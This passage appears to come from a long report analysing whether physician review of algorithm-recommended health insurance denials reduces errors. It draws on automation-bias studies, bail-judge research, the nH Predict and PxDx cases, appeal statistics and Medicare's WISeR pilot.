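Participants adjusted 63% of the estimates, so they weren't simply approving whatever they received. But they were less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors (60%) than the others (64%), and they made smaller changes when they did. Even so, most thought a human should nearly always monitor algorithms that make important decisions. The participants were not experts in predicting test scores, and a physician who knows what a dragging foot can mean may do better if she sees that part of the chart.

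## Whether human review makes decisions more accurate

A reviewer can correct a program's mistakes but also add new ones. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's study did both when they adjusted an algorithm's estimates, and their predictions ended up slightly less accurate. Whether a physician's review makes an insurer's denials more accurate depends on how often the program is wrong and how well the physician tells its good recommendations from its bad ones.

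### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a program recommends denials and a physician checks each one before it takes effect. Let e be the share of recommended denials that are wrong, d the share of the wrong ones that she reverses, and f the share of the right ones that she reverses by mistake. Joan Pratt's denial was wrong, and the physician who signed it did not reverse it. Review reduces the number of errors only if

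e·d > (1 − e)·f

The left side is the share of all recommended denials that the physician correctly reverses, and the right side is the share that she wrongly reverses. In the table, a physician reviews 10,000 recommended denials and reverses 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. These rates are invented.

| | Program wrong 12% of the time | Program wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
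| Wrong denials before review | 1,200 | 500 |
| Wrong denials she reverses | 480 | 200 |
| Right denials she reverses by mistake | 440 | 475 |
| Wrong denials that remain | 720 | 300 |
| Total errors after review | 1,160 | 775 |

Review by the same physician cuts the worse program's errors slightly, from 1,200 to 1,160, but raises the better program's errors from 500 to 775, because she has fewer mistakes to find and more correct denials to wrongly overturn. At her level of skill, review reduces errors only if the program is wrong more than about 11% of the time.

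If the reviewer reversed denials at random, d and f would be equal, and review would improve accuracy only when more than half of the recommendations were wrong. Few programs make errors that often, but Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment insurance fraud did.

Counting errors treats a wrong denial and a wrong payment as equally serious. Pratt could lose some of the use of her foot, while an insurer that wrongly pays for a scan loses the price of the scan. If a wrong denial is three times as serious as a wrong payment, the total harm at a 5% error rate is 500 × 3 = 1,500 before review. After review, it is 300 × 3 for the remaining wrong denials plus 475 for the wrong payments, or 1,375, so review reduces the total harm. Review would do more harm than good only if the program's error rate were below 4%.

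The weight of three is a value judgment, and it should vary with the treatment, because wrongly paying for an unnecessary operation can hurt the patient as well as the insurer. The calculation also leaves out the physician's salary and the days patients spend waiting for her decision.

A physician who reviews only denials cannot catch requests that the program wrongly approved. The review can correct wrong denials, so the insurer may pay more claims, but overpayments remain. Reviewing only denials may still be sensible if wrong denials are much worse than wrong approvals.

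The arithmetic also shows why regulators can learn so little from override rates. The physician in the table reverses about 9% of denials when the program is worse and about 7% when it is better. An examiner who saw only those two figures would probably think the reviews were about equally useful, although they reduce errors in the first case and increase them by more than half in the second.

### People and AI together

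*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

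People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), as a claims reviewer does.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (0.46). When the AI did, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two experiments that used the same design and an AI with 73% accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone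 and 90% with the AI.

Most of those experiments used older AI that produced predictions rather than text. For generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so the evidence for the shortfall is weaker than the total suggests. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

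The two analyses differ on what might help. In the 2024 analysis, explanations from the AI made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answer. They also improved more when people and AI handled different parts of the task, and those combinations compared better with the best single performer. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain the results.

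Trials with physicians had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a trial by Goh and coauthors in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone performed strongly. In a later trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and coauthors, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with their usual resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

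The 2024 results suggest that review could still help an insurer whose physicians judge medical necessity better than its program does, because the two together could outperform either alone. If the program is more accurate than the physicians, ordinary review would probably make its decisions less accurate.

### Accepting wrong advice

Reviewers can lower accuracy by accepting too many recommendations or by rejecting too many. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, keeps d low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes errors of omission, missing a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, acting on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Pratt's physician made an error of omission if she never looked for nerve damage because the summary did not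 mention any, or an error of commission if she read about the foot and signed anyway.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, by Dratsch and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. The researchers invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

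Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. After statistical adjustment, the physicians offered the flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

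*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports counts detailed enough to estimate e, d and f. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers and sources given by a language model called CORA, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

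We can now treat CORA's answers as the recommendations and the physicians as the reviewers. The counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, so e was 12.5%. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so d was about 34%. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so f was about 10%. CORA alone would have made 92 errors, the physicians with CORA made 128, and the physicians alone made 215.

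The physicians did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone, as in the pooled results. This is only a rough guide to claims decisions, because the questions came from public test sets that may have been in the model's training data, which would inflate its score. The physicians had also committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, whereas Pratt's physician saw the program's summary first. A person who has not yet formed a view may be easier to mislead.

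When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians were more likely to abandon their answer if at least one source seemed to support CORA. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 where no source seemed to support CORA. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign sources at random, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, a denial summary that cites passages from the chart and the policy could well discourage a reviewer from reading the rest of the chart.

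Some studies find much less harm. In a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), wrong AI output led pathologists into error, on the strictest definition, in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The rate is low in large part because the AI was wrong only 120 times, and the 12 errors are a tenth of those. An accurate program can make automation bias look rare even if reviewers are poor at catching its mistakes.

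### Overriding good advice

Most evidence from real decisions predates today's language models and concerns simple risk scores in courts and social services. It shows that officials often disagree with software, but many disagree in the wrong cases.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial and could legally consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest. An algorithm scored that risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

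It is hard to measure whether those overrides were right, because a defendant in jail can't miss court, so nobody observes what would have happened after release. Similarly, if an insurer denies a scan and the patient never has one, the insurer may never learn what the scan would have shown.

Angelova and colleagues worked around this by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release many defendants whom strict judges would detain, and those defendants' outcomes help estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a judge who preferred to release more people did not count as less accurate.

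At the same release rates, the judges' overrides raised missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% above the average. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, warns that the sample of judges is small, so the exact shares are less certain than the finding that judges vary widely.

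Requiring a human to have real authority may not be enough to make decisions more accurate. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that letting officials use discretion is unlikely to protect people, even when the officials do more than rubber-stamp an algorithm's advice. It cites police who followed incorrect advice from algorithms they were supposed to oversee, and judges who regularly departed from advice in harmful ways. Giving either group more authority would not make it better at recognizing mistakes.

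Officials can also accept advice for some kinds of people and reject it for others. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score.

An insurer that measures only its reviewers' overall accuracy would miss differences between groups of patients. If reviewers reversed 60% of wrong denials for one group and 20% for another group of the same size, d would still be 40% and every total in the first table would stay the same, but the second group would be left with twice as many wrong denials as the first.

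### Language models on insurance claims

Few studies have tested current software on insurance claims. *AI-Based Claims Handling* (Winder, Hommel and Hildebrand, 2025) reports three studies run at the University of St. Gallen. The first compared language models with human insurance clerks on standardized exam cases. The second tested the models on simulated claims from four areas of insurance, and the third compared their assessments of real claims with those of an expert claims administrator. The models were close to perfect on simple claims and up to 94% accurate on complex ones involving several parties and policies. They often did better than the human benchmarks and reduced "claims leakage", the industry's term for insurers paying more than they should.

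The "up to 94%" figure is the best result on complex claims, not the average. For the real claims, the comparison measures agreement with an expert, who could also be wrong. Cases built around damage reports and policy documents may also be easier to score than a dispute over whether a patient needs a scan.

Even a reliable accuracy figure advertised by an insurer would not give e, the error rate among denials alone. Suppose a program decides 10,000 claims with 94% accuracy, making 600 errors, and denies 1,000 of the claims. If 300 of the errors are wrong denials, 30% of its denials are wrong, and the physician from the first table would remove far more errors than she added. If only 60 are wrong denials, the rate is 6%, and she would add more errors than she removed.

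Winder and colleagues compared models with clerks but did not test how a clerk's review changes a model's accuracy. Their results make it plausible that software now outperforms people on some claims. In the pooled experiments, adding a person usually reduced accuracy when the software outperformed people.

Some errors are almost impossible to catch by reviewing one claim at a time. In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues gave six language models 1,388 vehicle claims with accident photographs. They varied the claimant's recorded gender (male, female, non-binary or not specified) and whether the model received a name and a description of the accident, but kept the underlying claim the same. The 16 versions of each claim produced 133,248 evaluations of eligibility, damage and payment across the six models.

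With all the information included, none of the models treated men and women significantly differently. Under some conditions, three models showed disparities involving non-binary claimants or those who had not specified a gender. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, awarded claimants with no specified gender $128 to $288 more when given a name. Without the name, that gap disappeared, but the model favored non-binary claimants over men. GPT-4o had seven significant disparities, GPT-5 had one, and the other three models had none.

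Huang and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they point out that past decisions are a poor standard of correctness because a single adjuster usually decides each real claim. But if identical claims get different payments, at least one payment must be wrong. A reviewer looking at one damaged bumper could not tell that a box on the form had lowered the estimate by $200. However careful she was, she would rarely catch this kind of error, so her d for it would be close to zero. To find it, someone would have to run the same claim through the model again with a different answer in the box, or compare thousands of claims.

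### When reviewers catch mistakes

The most encouraging evidence comes from a technical fault in a child welfare hotline's scoring system. In 2016, Allegheny County began giving the hotline's workers a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For some time, the system got some of its inputs wrong, often recording a zero where a family had a history, so it displayed incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared these with the scores workers should have seen.

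The workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had good reason to investigate. The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and clearly did so only among the highest scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers overrode the tool differently for Black and white children.

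These workers had information that the faulty score left out, because they heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. The better bail judges also seem to have made good use of facts the algorithm did not consider. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, these judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Extra information therefore helps only reviewers who can tell which parts of it matter. Pratt's physician, who saw only the program's summary, had less information than the program.

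Reviewers need time to use extra information. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to check. Denials are often harder to check than approvals. A reviewer can confirm that Pratt has a dragging foot by reading one line of her chart, but must read the whole chart to confirm that she has no sign of nerve damage. No one could do that in the few seconds that some insurers' physicians have reportedly spent on a denial.

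*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) is the only one of these studies that tested time pressure directly. In 560 AI-assisted assessments, medical experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in tissue samples. The AI led them to switch from a right judgment to a wrong one 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. There were too few switches to test this pattern properly.

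Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without being penalized. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of a recommendation from that of the information behind it. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not require money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges already had access to the risk predictions, and the state did not change how it calculated them. Albright compared these cases with high-risk ones, which got no such recommendation, and accounted for some judges having previously ignored the predictions. She estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

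Her explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame if things go wrong. The results fit this explanation, though she did not observe the judges' motives. An insurer's physician may be in a similar position. If she approves a scan that the program recommended denying and it proves unnecessary, she alone is responsible, whereas she can blame the program if she signs a wrong denial. An insurer could reduce this pressure by showing her the relevant records without a proposed outcome and having her record her decision before she sees the program's.

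Reviewers are also more likely to improve if they learn when the software is wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes the closest test, a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Physicians saw these warnings before deciding, so the trial doesn't show whether they learn from finding out later that they were wrong.

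Feedback can mislead if it covers only some mistakes. Angelova and colleagues found that after the less accurate judges heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Judges hear about people they should not have released, but they rarely learn which defendants they detained unnecessarily. An insurer's physician may likewise hear about expensive approvals that turned out to be unnecessary, but she doesn't hear about most wrong denials because the patients never appeal.

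To give reviewers fairer feedback, an insurer could draw recommended denials at random, including ones that its physicians later reversed, and send the full charts to independent clinicians who don't know what the program or the physician decided. The insurer could use their answers to estimate e, d and f. The sample would have to be large. If 5% of recommended denials are wrong, a sample of 1,000 would include only about 50 wrong denials, and a physician who seemed to catch 40% of them might be catching from about 26% to 54%.

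## What insurers' use of automation has shown

Nobody outside the insurers can look up how often their claims software is wrong. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* quotes Michelle Mello's complaint that insurers say they are unfairly vilified but haven't shared the data that would support that claim. The public's information comes from lawsuits, journalists, government investigators and appeal statistics, and, since January 2026, from a Medicare pilot that pays companies to review requests with AI.

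### nH Predict and nursing-home care

After a hospital stay, an older patient may need weeks of nursing and therapy in a skilled nursing facility. Medicare Advantage insurers pay for this "post-acute" care as long as they consider it medically necessary. When an insurer decides to stop paying, the patient receives a notice and has to appeal, pay for further care themselves, or leave the facility.

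UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with past patients. Even a good estimate is too short for many people. If half of similar patients went home within 17 days, an insurer that stopped paying for everyone on day 17 would cut off the other half too early. The harm depends on whether staff use the estimate to decide when payment ends.

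The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In their complaint, they also alleged that managers pressed staff to keep stays close to the predicted length. UnitedHealth's Optum division denies that the tool decides coverage. In *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, also from Becker's, an Optum spokesperson describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and providers what care a patient may need. Optum says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

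No court has decided who is right. Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked several of the legal claims but allowed two contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs say the company used AI instead. The case therefore depends largely on who made the decisions rather than on whether they were correct, so UnitedHealth could lose even if a careful physician would have denied the same coverage.

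In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians, how much money the company expected to save, and how it evaluated the staff who recommended care. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) does not require UnitedHealth to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, so a trial may reveal little about how accurate the predictions are. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of medical directors and care coordinators had helped decide to issue the notices, but that doesn't establish whether they judged the cases themselves or followed the tool's estimate.

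Under *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs must ask the court to certify a class by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August, the two sides were still arguing about damages. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid because they would not have paid the same premiums had they known about nH Predict. On this theory, review by a person is part of what customers buy, and they are owed money if they didn't get it.

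### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), was much simpler. It checked whether the test or procedure in each claim was on a list of those Cigna considered appropriate for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the system put the claim in a batch for a physician to deny. In March 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported that Cigna's physicians had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

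Cigna replied that PxDx was a basic sorting tool, not AI, that helped it pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive tests. It also said that PxDx kept nobody from getting care, since the review took place after treatment. A patient could still get a bill for the test.

If ProPublica's figures are right, the physicians reviewed the denials in name only. No one can read a chart in 1.2 seconds, so they could have caught almost none of the program's mistakes. The speed alone doesn't prove that many of the denials were wrong, because a program can correctly find that a policy excludes a test for a certain diagnosis. But if a decision depended on the patient's medical history, nobody had checked that history.

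Cigna's PxDx system used fixed rules, so a regulation that covered only machine learning would not apply to it. Because a physician signed every denial, Cigna could truthfully say that a physician had made each decision.

### The Senate investigation

In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS denied requests for post-acute care at about three times their overall denial rates, and Humana denied them at more than 16 times its overall rate.

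The investigators also obtained internal documents about automation. CEPR, a US think tank that opposes extending prior authorization in Medicare, says in its summary that UnitedHealthcare promoted the benefits of "Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization" in its documents, and that CVS began using an AI program in 2021 to cover less post-acute care. These documents are better evidence of what the companies hoped to gain than of how they decided any one patient's claim.

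UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. In the March 2026 order, the court says the denial rate more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the increase is hard to attribute to nH Predict, because the tool was already in use when the rate was 10.9%. By UnitedHealth's account, the company started using it on 1 July 2019. Insurers could also suspend prior authorization in 2020 because of the pandemic, which may have made that year's rate unusually low. And the increase was in refused requests, while the lawsuit is largely about ending care that had already begun. UnitedHealthcare was automating other parts of its process in those years, which may have contributed to the increase, but the figures can't show by how much.

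### What appeals reveal

Medicare Advantage insurers have to report their appeals, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has the latest full figures. Insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those. That share has been above 80% every year since 2019.

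Of the 4.1 million denials, about 470,000 (11.5%) were appealed. Insurers reversed about 380,000 of them, which is four in five appealed denials and 9% of all denials. Nobody reconsidered the other 3.6 million, so the reversal rate doesn't show that four in five of all denials were wrong.

The appealed cases are also unlikely to be typical, since patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal. The table shows two hypothetical insurers that each issue 1,000 denials and have identical appeal figures, close to the 2024 average. It assumes that every appeal is decided correctly.

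| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 130 | 500 |
| Wrong denials appealed and reversed | 93 | 93 |
| Right denials appealed and upheld | 22 | 22 |
| Overturn rate | 81% | 81% |
| Wrong denials that nobody appealed | 37 | 407 |

Insurer A is wrong 13% of the time and Insurer B 50% of the time. Most patients wrongly denied by Insurer A file an appeal, compared with fewer than one in five at Insurer B. The overturn rate is the same for both, so it doesn't show which insurer is wrong more often.

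Real appeals don't always reach the right answer either. KFF points out that a denial may be reversed because the doctor supplied a document missing from the original request. Pratt's denial would count as the insurer's error if the note about her foot was already in the file, but arguably not if her doctor had forgotten to send it.

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleged that nH Predict had a 90% error rate, but it based that figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. If both figures were right, about two of every 1,000 denials would have been reviewed on appeal, too few to support an estimate for the rest.

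Overturn rates also depend on how the appeal system works. In 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Medicare Advantage insurers may reverse a larger share because they must automatically send any denial they uphold to an independent reviewer. The Medicare Advantage overturn rate hasn't necessarily fallen from 80.7%, because the 67% figure covers only the largest insurers and standard (non-urgent) requests, and KFF weighted it by enrollment.

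### A random sample of denials

Estimating the error rate requires a sample that includes patients who never appealed. The inspector general of the US health department drew such a sample for an audit published in April 2022. Reviewers examined 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They concluded that 13% of the prior authorization denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules and 18% of the payment denials were for claims that should have been paid.

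With only 250 cases, sampling error alone means the true error rate for prior authorization could be anywhere from about 9% to 17%. A rate of 13% is far below the 80% that the appeals seem to suggest, but if it still held in 2024, more than 500,000 of that year's denials would have refused patients care they were entitled to.

The auditors found mostly mundane causes. Some insurers added their own requirements to Medicare's, such as an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Some asked for documents that were unnecessary or already in the file. Many of the mistaken payment denials happened because staff overlooked a document or someone had set up software incorrectly. Human review would not fix an improper X-ray rule if the reviewer also had to apply it.

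The audit is a better guide than any overturn rate to how often insurers are wrong. However, it did not compare automated denials with human ones, and it took place before insurers had today's language models.

### Learning from past denials

Mello and colleagues, in their 2026 *Health Affairs* article and the accompanying policy brief, warn that a model trained on an insurer's past decisions can repeat the insurer's wrongful denials. The insurer's own tests may not reveal the problem. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 old decisions, including 100 denials, of which 13 were wrong. A model that reproduces every old decision will score 100% against those records. A better model that approves the 13 wrongly denied patients and matches every other decision will score 98.7%, so the insurer may well choose the worse one. Updating the records after successful appeals would help only with the denials that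 patients appealed.

A model that predicts which denials would survive an appeal could be even more harmful. Mello and colleagues note that its predictions may be based on the insurer's past behavior, which gives the insurer a reason to keep denying the same kinds of request. An insurer could also use such a model to find patients who are unlikely to appeal, though Mello and colleagues do not report any insurer doing so.

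Missing data is another problem, particularly for tools like nH Predict that estimate when a patient can leave a rehabilitation hospital. These tools rarely have information about whether anyone at home can help. Two 85-year-olds with the same hip fracture would get the same estimate, even if one lives with a daughter who is a nurse and the other lives alone on the third floor. A care coordinator could find this out with one phone call, but the answer won't matter if her employer expects her to follow the estimate.

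Mello and colleagues still want insurers to automate straightforward approvals and use AI to write clearer letters, but they want a clinician to assess complex requests without first seeing an AI's summary and recommended denial. They acknowledge that there is little hard evidence of how well these tools perform. KFF Health News's *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* quotes Mello as saying that AI could "replicate a bad human system". Her comparison is useful because it doesn't assume that claims decisions were good before insurers automated them.

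### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. On 1 January 2026, it began requiring it for more than a dozen services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, hired one technology company per state to review requests with the help of AI. CMS says only a licensed clinician can recommend against payment, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

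CMS had reasons to examine some of these services more closely. Average spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds, rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, and the health department's inspector general had warned of possible fraud.

The controversial part is that CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from denied claims, though it said it would penalize them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). The share is up to 25%, according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* from HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy newsletter that wants the program to end. The newsletter also reports that CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". At 25%, a company could earn up to $5,300 by refusing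 one skin substitute at the 2024 average price. WISeR introduced the software and the financial incentive together, so public anger at the program could be about either.

The only effect of WISeR that researchers have measured so far is a drop in use of the services it targets. In a research letter published in October in the Journal of the American Medical Association, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared how use changed after the launch in the six pilot states and in the rest of the country. After subtracting the change elsewhere, they found that use of epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% from earlier levels in the first six months, and use of the other targeted services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Use of services that did not need approval didn't change significantly.

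Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. They also could not separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorization, because the comparison states did not require prior authorization for most of these services. Human reviewers with paper forms might have reduced use just as much. Some of the drop may have occurred because doctors stopped requesting treatments that now required more paperwork, not because requests were denied.

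Early approval rates in WISeR were low. One company in Washington had approved 47% of the requests it decided by 30 March, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*. In Texas, officials estimated that 62% of requests succeeded on the first try. In 2024, CMS approved about 77% of requests under traditional Medicare's older prior authorization rules, and Medicare Advantage insurers approved about 92%. These programs cover different services, and CMS chose the ones in WISeR because it suspected overuse, so a lower approval rate was to be expected. A first refusal may also mean only that a document was missing.

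The company in Texas, Cohere Health, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. That could be true with a 62% approval rate if clinicians denied the rest. The statement doesn't cover how long the clinicians spent on each request or what the software had shown them.

Many of the complaints are about delay. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to a clinic for back injections. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to return about a month later for the injection. *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* reports that doctors in Washington state complained of "blanket denials" and appeals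 that took weeks. CMS says the program should reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

Internal records support the complaints about how the program was run. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for the records and has published about 1,800 pages. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm to patients. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, within three months of the launch CMS had asked at least four of the six companies to explain problems such as slow responses and technical failures, or to submit plans to fix them. CMS later ordered Virtix Health, the company in Washington, to submit such a plan because the company had missed its deadlines, according to HEALTH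 CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

EFF and the newsletter are campaigning against the program, and complaints come from people for whom it went badly. The requests from CMS are stronger evidence, because CMS had good reason to want the pilot to look successful. But these requests mostly concern late answers and broken systems, not whether the answers were medically right. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) argue in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* that the records show a need for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government. Better-run software with the same payment scheme might meet CMS's deadlines and still refuse too much care.

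CMS plans to continue. Internal documents describe adding more services and exempting doctors whose requests nearly always comply with the rules.

### Comparing denials with and without the software

Researchers would need to know how many denials the same insurer would have issued without software to find out whether the software causes more of them. Comparing different insurers is a poor substitute. The first two columns below come from KFF's figures for 2024, and the third is their product.

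| Insurer | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth denied the largest share of requests, about three times Elevance's share, yet both issued about 13 denials per 100 members. An insurer that requires approval for many routine services will approve most of those requests, which lowers its denial rate without helping anyone. All of these insurers may use software, and the figures don't separate the requests it influenced from the rest.

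Counting denials "made by AI" wouldn't show how much software influences decisions. Physicians signed the PxDx denials, UnitedHealth says its staff decide coverage, and CMS requires a clinician for every WISeR refusal. An accurate count of denials that software issued alone might be close to zero for all three, even if the software had in effect decided thousands of cases.

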